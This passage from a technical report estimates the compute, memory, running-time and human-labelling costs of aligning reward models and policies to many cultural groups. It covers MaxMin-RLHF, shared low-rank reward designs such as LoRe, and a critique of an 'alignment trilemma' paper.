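operations. Assume that a modern GPU, the type of chip that trains most language models, manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Training then takes 6,000 seconds, or an hour and 40 minutes. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, so the whole run costs about $5. At PRISM's rates, the annotators' pay for the same comparisons would be about £29,000.

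Actual training runs need roughly this much computing. In *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another, training a reward model on the full MultiPref dataset took about 1.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

If the 50,000 comparisons come from ten equally large groups and each group gets its own reward model, the total computing time is unchanged, because each comparison trains only one model and there are ten runs of ten minutes each. In general, if group $u$ supplies $T_u$ tokens and each model has $N$ parameters, training takes $6N\sum_u T_u$ operations, which depends on the total amount of text and not on the number of groups. The total rises if each new culture brings additional comparisons, but labeling those comparisons costs thousands of times more than training on them.

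Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead trained several reward models to predict the same preferences and averaged their scores to reduce errors. When every model in such an ensemble learns from all the data, training ten models takes ten times as long as training one. The same is true of the ensembles that Halpern and colleagues use to match the split of opinion. Even so, training ten models in this example would take 17 GPU-hours and cost about $50.

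Finding the groups by clustering costs more than training on groups known in advance. Each round of MaxMin-RLHF's sorting algorithm adds a scoring pass over all the comparisons for every reward model, on top of the training. With $k$ groups and $T$ tokens in total, a round costs

$$(2k + 6)\,NT$$

operations. Scoring already costs as much as training with three groups, and more than three times as much with ten. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm needed four rounds to sort two groups. Four rounds with ten groups would take about 29 GPU-hours, or $85. That is seventeen times the cost of training on known groups, but still very little money. A developer could reduce it by scoring only some of each person's comparisons, at the risk of putting more people in the wrong group.

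### Scoring answers during reinforcement learning

To find the worst-served group, MaxMin-RLHF needs scores from every group's reward model at every step. For each token and parameter, writing the answer takes 2 operations, running the starting model to compute the drift penalty takes another 2, and each reward model takes 2. Updating the policy takes 6. With $k$ groups and models of equal size, the total is

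$$2 + 2 + 2k + 6 = 10 + 2k$$

This gives 12 operations with one reward model, 30 with ten and 110 with fifty. Going from one culture to ten multiplies the operations by 2.5.

A developer could instead train a separate policy for each group, which takes $12k$ operations, or 120 for ten groups. This assumes each policy trains on as many answers as the single policy would. If the ten policies split the same prompts between them, the total would stay at 12, but each policy would get only a tenth of the training.

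One shared network with a small output head for each group takes the least computing. The network processes the answer once, and each head turns the result into one group's score. Each head has only a few thousand weights, compared with the network's 8 billion, so the count stays near 12 even with ten heads.

These counts leave out several things, most of which would make the extra reward models a smaller part of the total. PPO's critic, an additional network, adds about 8 operations if it is the same size as the policy. The totals then become 20 and 38, and the ratio between them falls from 2.5 to 1.9. Updating the policy four times on each batch of answers adds 18 operations, which without a critic gives totals of 30 and 48, a ratio of 1.6. The counts also leave out the prompts and the extra work of processing very long answers.

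The size of the reward models matters more. A developer might train an 8-billion-parameter policy with 70-billion-parameter reward models. Each reward model then adds 17.5 operations per token for every parameter of the policy, and going from one reward model to ten raises the total from 27.5 to 185. Ten reward models with 800 million parameters each would take no more computation to run than one with 8 billion.

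The cost of adding reward models depends on the length of the training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the number of answers to score as $B \times G \times N$, where $B$ is the number of prompts in a batch, $G$ the number of answers to each prompt and $N$ here the number of batches. With 512 prompts, 8 answers and 100,000 batches, every reward model has to score about 400 million answers. At 500 tokens each, that takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 2,300 GPU-hours and costs $6,700, so nine extra reward models would cost about $60,000. A run with 31,000 prompts, the number InstructGPT used, and 8 answers to each would need only 1.4 GPU-hours of scoring per reward model, or about $4. The guide recommends smaller reward models, and says that production systems also store the weights at lower precision to speed up scoring.

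MaxMin-RLHF could also work with less scoring than its published algorithm uses. The update needs a score for every answer only from the worst-served group. For the other groups, it needs just an average, which a developer could estimate from part of the batch. Scoring an eighth of the answers for the other nine groups would cut the count from 30 to about 14. But the averages would be noisier, so the algorithm would pick the wrong group more often.

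### Memory

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 16 GB. Ten such models take up 160 GB, the full memory of two 80 GB GPUs.

Training a model takes several times more memory than running it, because the GPUs also hold the gradients and the optimiser's records for every weight. At an assumed 16 bytes per parameter, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB. A developer can train the groups' reward models one after another, so this figure doesn't grow with the number of groups. During reinforcement learning, however, the GPUs must hold the policy (128 GB), the starting model (16 GB) and every reward model (16 GB each) at once. The total is 160 GB with one reward model and 304 GB with ten, plus working memory for the answers.

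Small teams can run into this limit early. Zhang, Chen and colleagues could not run PPO with three separate reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama, because they would have had to load all three during training. The three sets of weights come to only 42 GB, so a team with more GPUs would probably have managed.

Models can also take turns in GPU memory. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Tencent uses to train models for its WeChat app. Swapping a 32-billion-parameter model in or out takes 30 to 60 seconds, which is minor when generation and training take tens of minutes, but ten such swaps would add 5 to 10 minutes to every step. Swapping ten 8-billion-parameter models would add perhaps one or two minutes if swap time is proportional to size. Wu and colleagues warn that swapping can become a bottleneck when the system discards many answers and has to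 replace them, because the policy and the reward model then change places more often.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare three designs by the number of weights to train and load. For a network with $M$ weights and output heads with $L$ weights each, $k$ separate reward models need $k(M+L)$ weights, while a shared network with $k$ heads needs $M+kL$. The third design adds an adapter for each reward model, a small set of $A$ extra weights that adjusts the shared network, and needs $M+kL+kA$. With a network of about 8 billion weights and adapters of 20 million each, ten reward models need about 8.2 billion weights instead of 80 billion.

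Adapters save memory but not time. Each adapter changes the network's internal calculations, so the network has to process every answer once for each group. Heads save both because they all use the same final result from the network, which processes each answer only once. The table shows the memory and time needed for ten groups with 8-billion-parameter models.

| Design | Operations per token and parameter | Memory for reward-model weights | Policies to keep after training |
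|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 12 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Ten reward models | 30 | 160 GB | 1 |
| Shared network, ten adapters | about 30 | about 16 GB | 1 |
| Shared network, ten heads | about 12 | about 16 GB | 1 |
| Ten reward models, ten policies | 120 | 16 GB at a time | 10 |

The last column matters because a developer can stop running the reward models once training ends but must keep every policy available for as long as people use it. Dividing users among ten policies also makes it harder to keep each GPU busy.

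### Running times on real systems

Generating the answers accounts for 2 of the 12 operations in the count, or 17%, but it takes most of the running time on real systems. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the running time of RLHF. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports between 64% and 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the share rising as longer answers were allowed.

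Generation is slow because the policy produces one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for each one. A reward model processes a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the GPU much more efficiently. The difference is larger with long answers, because most of the GPUs' capacity sits idle while the last few are being generated. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' test with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, each GPU averaged 13.71 trillion operations a second while most answers were in progress, and only 0.11 trillion near the end.

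Extra reward models therefore slow training less than an estimate based on the operation count alone. If generation takes 68.4% of the time and the rest is divided in proportion to the operations, with 2 for the starting model, 2 for the reward model and 6 for the update, one reward model takes 6.3% of the time. Nine more make each step 1.6 times as long, instead of the 2.5 times estimated from the operation count.

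Two sets of timings allow a more direct estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical figures for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs: 30 to 45 seconds for generation, 5 to 8 for scoring, 4 to 6 for the starting model and 8 to 12 for the update. *RELACE* (2026) trains AI agents with a method that makes an extra pass over finished text to judge which actions helped. The pass is the same kind of work as scoring with a reward model, although it is not one. It took 6.85 seconds of an 86-second iteration, while generation took 49.16. The last column below adds nine more scoring passes, run one after another.

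| Basis for the estimate | Share of time spent on generation | Time per step with ten reward models, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 17% | 2.5 times |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | about 60% | 1.9 times |
| *RELACE* | 57% | 1.7 times |
| Wang and colleagues | 68% | 1.6 times |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues, longest answers | 82% | 1.3 times |

For cultural alignment, the middle of this range is more plausible than the bottom. The 82% comes from long reasoning problems, whereas people who ask for advice or a wedding toast usually get shorter answers. Wang and colleagues examined a million real chatbot conversations and found that the median answer had 378 tokens.

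Scoring can also start on finished answers while the policy is still generating others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the time this saves in a method that adds a scoring stage to the training of generative reward models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra scoring lengthened each step from 156 to 289 seconds when it ran separately, but only to 196 seconds when it overlapped with generation. With a 32-billion-parameter model, overlapping reduced the increase from 33% to 17%. MaxMin-RLHF could also overlap scoring with generation, since it doesn't need the groups' averages until all the answers are complete.

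Scoring can still add a lot of running time. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) tests a method that alters individual sentences in an answer and scores the result again to measure how much each sentence contributed. With a 9-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of only 2 billion, running time rose by 81.5%, mostly because of the extra scoring. Extra reward models will also lengthen each step by a larger proportion as engineers make generation faster. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduced generation time by up to 34.6% by changing how the GPUs share the work. With that improvement, ten reward models would make a step about 1.75 times as long in the example based on Wang and colleagues' figures, instead of 1.6 times.

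Still, ordinary inefficiency can waste as much computing as adding several cultures would use. Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHFless* that about 22% of GPU time in one GRPO setup was spent processing the same prompts repeatedly. Three extra reward models, at 6.3% each, would have taken less. Their system, which avoids this repetition and releases idle GPUs, cut costs by up to 44.8%.

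### Reported GPU-hours and current prices

The operation count is useful for comparing designs but far too inaccurate for setting a budget. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), each PPO run took 24 to 48 hours on four H100s, or 96 to 192 GPU-hours. The shorter datasets needed about 30,000 answers. If those averaged 500 tokens, the operation count for a 7-billion-parameter model comes to less than one GPU-hour. A critic and repeated updates would explain a small part of the hundredfold gap. The rest presumably comes from slow generation and software that left the GPUs underused.

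At $2.95 an hour, one of these runs costs about $280 to $570. If ten reward models make each step 1.3 to 1.9 times as long, they add roughly $85 to $510. The hourly price is fairly uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an October index of $2.74 for completed rentals, against a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. Newer GPUs cost more per hour but also do more work in that time, so using them doesn't necessarily make training more expensive.

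Training separate policies takes more computing. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen models to Cantonese and published the computing time for each stage. Their 8-billion-parameter model took 103 hours of further pretraining on Google's TPU chips, then 47 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning, 14 of DPO and 441 of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used rules to check the answers, so almost none of its 441 hours went on a reward model. At the H100 price, the GPU stages come to about $1,500, and repeating them for ten languages would cost about $15,000. For the larger, 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone took 1,256 GPU-hours.

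*MOSLIM* (2025) compares ways of training 7-billion-parameter models for several preferences at once. Rewarded soups, which trains separate policies and averages their weights, took 400 GPU-hours. MOSLIM, which trains one policy using a single reward model with several heads, took 164. Training the heads can take very little compute. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), training heads in 540 configurations on a 2-billion-parameter network took about nine GPU-minutes, or one second each, excluding the time to run the network once over the data and store its outputs.

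Training separate policies takes much less computing with DPO, which needs no generation or scoring during training. Each token takes about 8 operations per parameter, 6 for the update and 2 to run the starting model. On the 50,000 comparisons in the earlier example, the total is 2.2 GPU-hours, whether the developer trains one policy on everything or ten policies on a tenth each. With ten policies, the developer still has to store and serve them all, and each learns from less data.

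### Costs the calculation leaves out

A published training time usually covers only the run that worked. Lambert reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before settling on the final version. He also describes a DPO stage in which trying a full set of learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. That is at least 1,150 GPU-hours, or $3,400, even though a single DPO run is cheap.

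Suppose a developer tries five learning rates with three random seeds each. Training the reward models fifteen times on the 50,000 comparisons takes 25 GPU-hours, however many groups there are. Training the policy in fifteen PPO runs like those in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* costs between $4,200 and $8,500, and using ten reward models lengthens each run. Groups may also need different settings. Cheng and colleagues tried eight learning rates when further pretraining their larger model and found that it needed about half the rate of the smaller one. A reward model for a culture with 500 comparisons may likewise need different settings from one with 20,000, so an engineer has to check each model.

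The amount of evaluation also grows with the number of groups. A single policy needs a test for each group, and the developer has to repeat these tests for every version it considers. If ten groups each have their own policy, checking whether each policy suits its own group best means testing every policy on every group, which takes a hundred tests.

Retraining adds to the computation. If opinion in one country changes, a developer with separate reward models can retrain only that country's, which takes ten minutes in the earlier example. But the policy has to go through reinforcement learning again before users notice any difference. If the developer replaces the pretrained model that the reward models are built on, it must retrain all of them. It should also repeat the tests for every culture, since pretrained models already encode values.

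Generative reward models could change the calculation most because they write out a verdict, which makes them slow for the same reason the policy is. If a verdict takes as long to write as the answer it judges, Wang and colleagues' proportions imply that going from one reward model to ten makes each step nearly five times as long. Shorter verdicts would reduce this. A developer could also give one reward model descriptions of ten different cultures. Only one reward model would then have to be held in memory, but it would still have to write ten verdicts on every answer.

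## Estimating how many human comparisons are needed

Human labels cost far more than the computing for a reward model, so what a developer can afford depends largely on how many comparisons are needed from each culture. Statistical theory can predict fairly well how that number grows as groups are added, but not the number itself.

### Bias and noise

Pooling biases the predictions for each group towards everyone else's preferences, while splitting leaves each group's model with less data and therefore noisier predictions.

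Suppose a small group chooses a family-first answer 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 60%. The others have supplied 1,000 such comparisons. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when a developer estimates the small group's 70%.

| Comparisons from the small group | Its own data only | Everything pooled | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
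| 25 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |

When the others supply most of the data, the two methods break even at roughly $p(1-p)/\Delta^2$ comparisons from the group, where $p$ is the group's probability of choosing the answer and $\Delta$ is the difference between that probability and everyone else's. Here the difference is 10 points, so the methods break even at $0.21/0.01 = 21$ comparisons. With a difference of 5 points, they would break even at 84. A group with fairly ordinary views can therefore be better served by pooling even after it has supplied dozens of comparisons, while a group with unusual views needs its own model after only a few.

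The last column combines the group's own estimate with everyone else's, which is more accurate than using either alone. The best weights depend on the gap between the groups, which the developer has to estimate, but even rough weights help when data are scarce.

The same trade-off applies to choosing the number of clusters when the groups are unknown. In Park and colleagues' bound for clustering, halving the noise term takes sixteen times as many comparisons per person, compared with four times for their method that learns a reward for each person. They attribute the slower rate partly to the proof, which has to cover every possible way of sorting people into clusters.

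### What shared structure saves

Groups can share data without sharing all their preferences if they care about the same few things to different degrees. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse this case for groups that the developer already knows. They write group $u$'s reward as

$$R_u(x,y) = \langle w_u, \psi(x,y)\rangle, \qquad w_u = U a_u$$

leaving out a constant that cancels in comparisons. Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and $w_u$ holds the group's weights on them. The matrix $U$, which is the same for everyone, condenses the $d$ features into $r$ scores. Those might measure deference to family, religiosity and bluntness. The group's own part, $a_u$, is just $r$ weights on these scores.

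With $M$ groups, separate models have $Md$ weights to learn and the shared design has $dr + Mr$. If $d = 4{,}096$, which is typical of a model with 8 billion parameters, and $r = 3$, ten groups need 40,960 weights with separate models and 12,318 with the shared design. An eleventh group adds 4,096 weights with separate models and 3 with the shared design.

The main theorem bounds the error in each group's learned reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every group at once,

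$$\|\hat w_u - w_u\|_{\Sigma_u} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two answers, averaged over the pairs that the group judged. $\hat w_u$ is the estimate of $w_u$, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each group, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. Inside the brackets, $r^2$ comes from learning the group's own weights, and $d\,r^2\log d/M$ comes from learning the shared matrix. The second term is divided by $M$ because all $M$ groups contribute data to that matrix. The logarithm is a small increase needed for the bound to hold for all groups together.

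The resulting policy's loss is at most about this error multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which is large if the comparisons rarely include the kinds of answer the best policy would write. The worst-covered group determines the coefficient for everybody. In theory, a large coefficient corresponds to showing annotators only secular answers. More comparisons of the same sort reduce the error, but slowly, because the coefficient stays large.

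### How many groups make sharing worthwhile

For a model trained on one group alone, the earlier bound that Zhong and colleagues improve on is $d/n$ for the squared error. Sharing gives a smaller bound when

$$r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} < d$$

which, for large $d$, means that $M$ must exceed about $r^2 \log d$. With $r = 3$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is $9 \times 8.3$, or about 75 groups. The table compares this result with a simple count of the weights to be learned. Both columns are relative to separate models and leave out the unknown constants and the small $\log(M/\delta)$ part.

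| Groups | Bound on squared error | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 times | 0.30 times |
| 75 | 1.0 times | 0.04 times |
| 200 | 0.38 times | 0.02 times |
| 1,500 | 0.05 times | 0.003 times |

For ten cultures, the bound column makes sharing look harmful, while the count column suggests that it saves more than two thirds of the human comparisons.

A simulation by Zhong and colleagues supports the weight count over the bound. It had 24 groups, 24 features and three shared scores. For that many features and scores, the bound implies that sharing helps only with about 46 groups or more. Sharing still gave a lower average error, 0.399 against 0.622 at 150 comparisons per group and 0.119 against 0.225 at 3,000, with half the groups supplying twice those numbers. If error falls inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons, separate models would have needed 2.4 to 3.6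 times as much data to match it, compared with a ratio of 4 between the weight counts. Models trained on pooled data stayed well short of the best policy however much data they had, even when every group had equal weight.

The simulated groups shared exactly three scores, which is the best case for the method, but a second theoretical result also suggests that fewer than 75 groups could be enough. In *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen and Wang (2024) find that, to bring a policy for one target group within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the total number of comparisons across all groups need only grow as $r(d+M)/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithms and constants, which is proportional to the number of weights. The figure of 75 is therefore better read as the point where one particular proof starts to guarantee a benefit, and the real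 threshold could be a handful of groups.

Every group must still provide its own data, even when groups share scores. Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss can't in general fall faster than $\sqrt{r/n}$, however many other groups take part. For example, a model that shares three scores across groups must still learn three weights from each group's own choices.

None of these formulas gives a practical budget for comparisons. Zhong and colleagues also bound the loss for groups whose choices fit no reward function, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For two groups choosing among three answers, their bound requires about 9 million comparisons per group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no rival strategy wins by a margin of more than 0.1. In their simulation of that case, the loss was already shrinking towards zero with 400 to 4,000 comparisons. The number required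 for the guarantee also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which rules it out for free text.

### Conditions that cultures may not meet

The shared bound holds only if every group supplies far more than $d$ comparisons. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, the countries in Community Alignment, which average more than 46,000 comparisons each, would meet this condition, but most countries in PRISM would not. This is a problem because small cultures most need to borrow data. In practice, many features of a language model overlap, so the effective number is probably much smaller than 4,096, but then the theorem's figures no longer apply directly.

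The groups must also differ enough, and evenly enough, for the data to identify every shared score. Suppose 49 of 50 cultures differ only in how much they value family and religion, and the last one cares about a third matter, such as ritual purity. All the data about the third score then come from that one culture, so sharing scores across groups helps least with values that only a small culture holds.

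A culture that joins later needs fewer comparisons. Park and colleagues show that a developer can freeze the scores learned from earlier participants and fit only the new culture's weights on them, so the number of comparisons needed from that culture grows with $r$, not $d$. This assumes that the existing scores cover everything the new culture cares about. If they don't, more comparisons won't help until the developer unfreezes the scores.

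Collecting more data from similar cultures can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Chen and Wang suppose that the target group's reward is a weighted mixture of other groups' rewards. They divide half of the comparisons in proportion to the size of those weights and the other half evenly. If the target resembles only one of ten cultures, that culture gets 55% of the comparisons instead of 10%, but the method saves nothing if the target resembles all ten equally. When the weights are unknown, researchers can estimate them from a small preliminary sample.

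Max-min training may also need extra data. Mukherjee and colleagues find that it needs additional comparisons to identify which group is worst off, which is harder when two groups are nearly tied. Zhong and colleagues' bound, by contrast, is the same whether the policy maximises the average, the product or the lowest of the groups' rewards. The results are compatible because picking the wrong one of two nearly tied groups lowers the worst-off group's reward only slightly, so a developer who only wants a good policy can usually tolerate the mistake.

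### What a comparison can reveal

Some facts about a population cannot be learned from choices between two answers, however many are collected, such as whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such correlations, but best-of-three choices can. A developer needs these correlations to guess a person's view of religion from their view of family duty. PRISM's ratings of up to four answers contain best-of-three choices, but a dataset that keeps only winning and losing pairs loses them.

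A single comparison per person can't separate indifference from strong disagreement, so repeating a question gives different information from asking a new one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) therefore separately counts how many combinations of person and task to sample and how often to repeat the same comparison within each. The distinction matters for any developer who wants to average rewards rather than votes.

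### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, stay tractable and be robust all at once. Representing values means keeping an error $\varepsilon$ small. Tractable means that the data and computing grow only polynomially. Robust means withstanding attacks and changes in what users ask, to within a tolerance $\delta$. For a global population, they state that $\varepsilon \le 0.01$ and $\delta \le 0.001$ together require on the order of $2^{d_{\text{context}}}$ operations or more, where $d_{\text{context}}$ is the number of dimensions that describe a context. They also estimate that true global representation takes 10 to 100 million samples, while current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 from similar annotators. (Community Alignment alone has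 over 200,000 comparisons.)

This is a position paper, accepted at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. Its abstract describes the result as proven, but its limitations section describes the arguments as "complexity sketches" whose worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. According to the same section, the framework sets no threshold for when a system is representative enough and includes no empirical test of how representative current systems are. The paper also warns that developers could use the result to excuse biased systems.

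The claim about sample size doesn't follow from the definition of representativeness, which concerns an average over people. For any quantity between 0 and 1, a random sample estimates the average to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, if it contains

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

people. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is the same for Iceland and for the world. Ten million people would bring the error down to 0.0004. By the same formula, a random sample of 1,000 gets within 0.043, yet the paper puts current systems, with about that many samples, at an error of around 0.3. If that figure is right, most of the error comes from who the annotators are or what training does with their answers. Hiring more of the same people wouldn't fix it.

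The exponential number of comparisons must therefore come from requiring robustness in every context. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a context, and the right answer can change arbitrarily with each combination. That gives about a million contexts, and learning the right answer in one tells you nothing about the others. An attacker can pick any context the developer skipped. The same would be true of a model trained to please one person with arbitrary preferences, so diversity doesn't cause the exponential growth. The growth also disappears if preferences have a regular structure. For example, a linear reward needs only 20 weights for the same 20 facts.

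The paper's estimate of the total ranges from $10^{16}$ to $10^{51}$ operations. If these are ordinary arithmetic operations, the lower figure is less than 1% of what it took to train the five-dollar reward model in the earlier example, and the upper one is beyond any conceivable computer. Ignoring constants, the two figures correspond to about 53 and 169 yes-or-no dimensions of context, so whether the computation is feasible depends on which number is closer to the truth.

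*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that when the space of tasks is large, a finite sample systematically under-covers rare situations with high losses, and concludes that oversight should concentrate on the critical ones. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns how to treat a body before burial, a random set of 50,000 comparisons has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, so a developer who cares about that topic has to write prompts for it deliberately.

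### Every group's view on every kind of question

Representing cultures properly multiplies the labels needed, because a developer can't learn from a global average how any particular culture differs from it. Suppose the developer wants to know how each of 50 groups divides on each of 200 kinds of question. That makes 10,000 combinations, and each needs its own sample. The table applies the formula above to each combination and prices the labels at the 58 pence that PRISM's annotators earned per set of answers.

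| Largest error wanted, in percentage points | Comparisons per combination | Total | Annotators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 184 | 1.8 million | £1.1 million |
| 5 | 738 | 7.4 million | £4.3 million |
| 1 | 18,444 | 184 million | £107 million |

Sahoo and colleagues' 10 to 100 million samples would be a reasonable estimate for this more ambitious goal, with an error of about 4 points at 10 million and 1.4 at 100 million. The number of samples needed is a product of factors rather than an exponential, so doubling the number of cultures only doubles it. Halving the error quadruples it, which is a good reason not to ask for more precision than the policy will use.

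Shared structure would further reduce the number of comparisons needed. If three scores for each group and three for each kind of question explained all 10,000 combinations, there would be about 750 numbers to learn. The two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map give some reason to hope for this, but they come from national averages of survey answers, and a few dimensions may not capture how people differ when choosing between chatbot replies.

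## Sharing one reward model across many groups

Training a separate reward model for each culture repeats a lot of work. Ten cultures may disagree about family duty or religion, but each of their ten models also has to learn what a clear and accurate answer looks like. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, instead trains one network that gives each answer a few scores, which are the same for everyone, and gives each person a short list of weights on those scores. It borrows from recommender systems, which use many people's choices to predict the preferences of someone who has made only a few.

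### Shared scores and separate weights

The reward for person or group $u$ has the same form as in Zhong and colleagues' analysis, but the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b}\, R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{u,b} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b} = 1$$

where $R_1, \dots, R_B$ are the shared scores and $w_{u,b}$ is the weight that $u$ puts on score $b$. In the simplest version, an existing reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of features $e(x,y)$, and a matrix $A$ turns those into the scores, $R(x,y) = A\,e(x,y)$. Only $A$ and the weights need training.

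In the job-abroad example, answer A puts the parents' wishes first and answer B advises taking the job.

| Shared score | Answer A | Answer B | Group 1's weight | Group 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family duty | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Personal freedom | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tact | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Group 1's rewards are 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so the model predicts that its members choose A 62% of the time. Group 2's rewards are 0.9 and 1.6, so its members should choose B 67% of the time. The network scored each answer only once. (Real shared scores come without names, and a developer has to guess what they measure.)

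With 4,096 features and 10 shared scores, $A$ has 40,960 numbers and each group adds 10. Fifty groups therefore need 41,460 trained numbers, compared with 400 billion for fifty separate models of 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of this reduction comes from leaving the big network unchanged, since fifty separate output heads on the same network would need only 204,800. With shared scores, a new group also needs fewer comparisons, which is a stronger reason to share them.

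### Training the scores and adding a newcomer

LoRe learns the scores and everybody's weights together, by minimising

$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{|D_u|} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r) \in D_u} -\log \sigma\big(w_u^\top (R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r))\big)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that it models each person's choices using that person's weights. Dividing by $|D_u|$, the number of comparisons from $u$, gives everyone the same influence on the scores however many comparisons they made. A developer could also let $u$ stand for a country. India and Iceland would then count equally, but each country's weights would describe only its average preferences.

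When a newcomer arrives, the developer keeps the scores fixed and finds the weights that best explain the newcomer's few choices:

$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r) \in D_{\text{new}}} -\log \sigma\big(w^\top (R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r))\big)$$

The weights must again be non-negative and add up to 1, but more than one set can fit the same judgments. Suppose a new group judges many pairs just like A and B and chooses the family-first answer 69% of the time. Weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 fit this, but so do 0.77, 0.23 and 0, so the developer can't tell whether the group cares about tact. To find out, the developer needs pairs that differ in other ways, such as a blunt and a tactful answer that give the same advice.

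### Other designs

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) independently proposes the reward-feature model, which has nearly the same design as LoRe. Its weights can be negative, so a single score for religious language can serve both people who want it and people who dislike it, whereas LoRe would need two opposite scores. Fitting a new person's weights is ordinary logistic regression, so it can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

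PAL represents each person as an ideal point, a mixture of a few shared prototypes, and rewards an answer according to its distance from that point. Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL is a special case of their formula. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the original PAL stores a list of weights under each user's ID, so it works only for people in the training data.

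Variational preference learning (VPL) and group preference optimisation (GPO) fit no new parameters for a new person or group. In VPL, an encoder turns a person's past choices into a code, which the reward model takes as input along with the answer. In GPO, a transformer predicts a group's next comparison from the earlier ones. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) combine an encoder with shared scores in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They object that LoRe and PAL give a person one exact list of weights even when that person has made only a handful of inconsistent choices. Their encoder produces a range of plausible preferences for each person, which narrows as the person makes more choices, and computes the weights from that range in a single pass.

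Adapters let groups differ in more than how they weight fixed scores. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the change to a weight matrix as $\Delta\Theta_u = B\,W_u$, where everyone shares the tall, narrow matrix $B$ and each person has their own $W_u$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and adapters of rank 8, $B$ and $W_u$ each have 32,768 numbers. Sharing $B$ therefore saves at most half of the adapter parameters, and a newcomer still has to supply enough data to train their own $W_u$.

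Adapters may be worth the extra resources they need compared with simple output heads. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspected that heads on one network would be too alike, and their policy scored 4.35 on a test of conversation when trained with adapter-based reward models, against 4.20 with heads. The standard errors were about 0.1, and all their reward models predicted the same preferences, so this is weak evidence about groups that disagree.

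Sparse reward experts make the weights depend on the prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, put several small scoring heads, the experts, on one frozen network, and a router sets each expert's weight for each prompt. Extra terms in the training loss encourage the use of few experts at a time and all of them across prompts, and keep the experts' scores different from one another. This partly answers Halpern and colleagues' objection that people's preferences depend on context, because a group's router could weight religion heavily in a condolence message and ignore it in a productivity tip.

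| Design | What everyone shares | What a new group must supply |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Scores | A few comparisons, to fit non-negative weights |
| Reward-feature model | Network and scores | About 10 to 50 comparisons, to fit weights of either sign |
| PAL | Prototypes | Comparisons, to fit weights on the prototypes |
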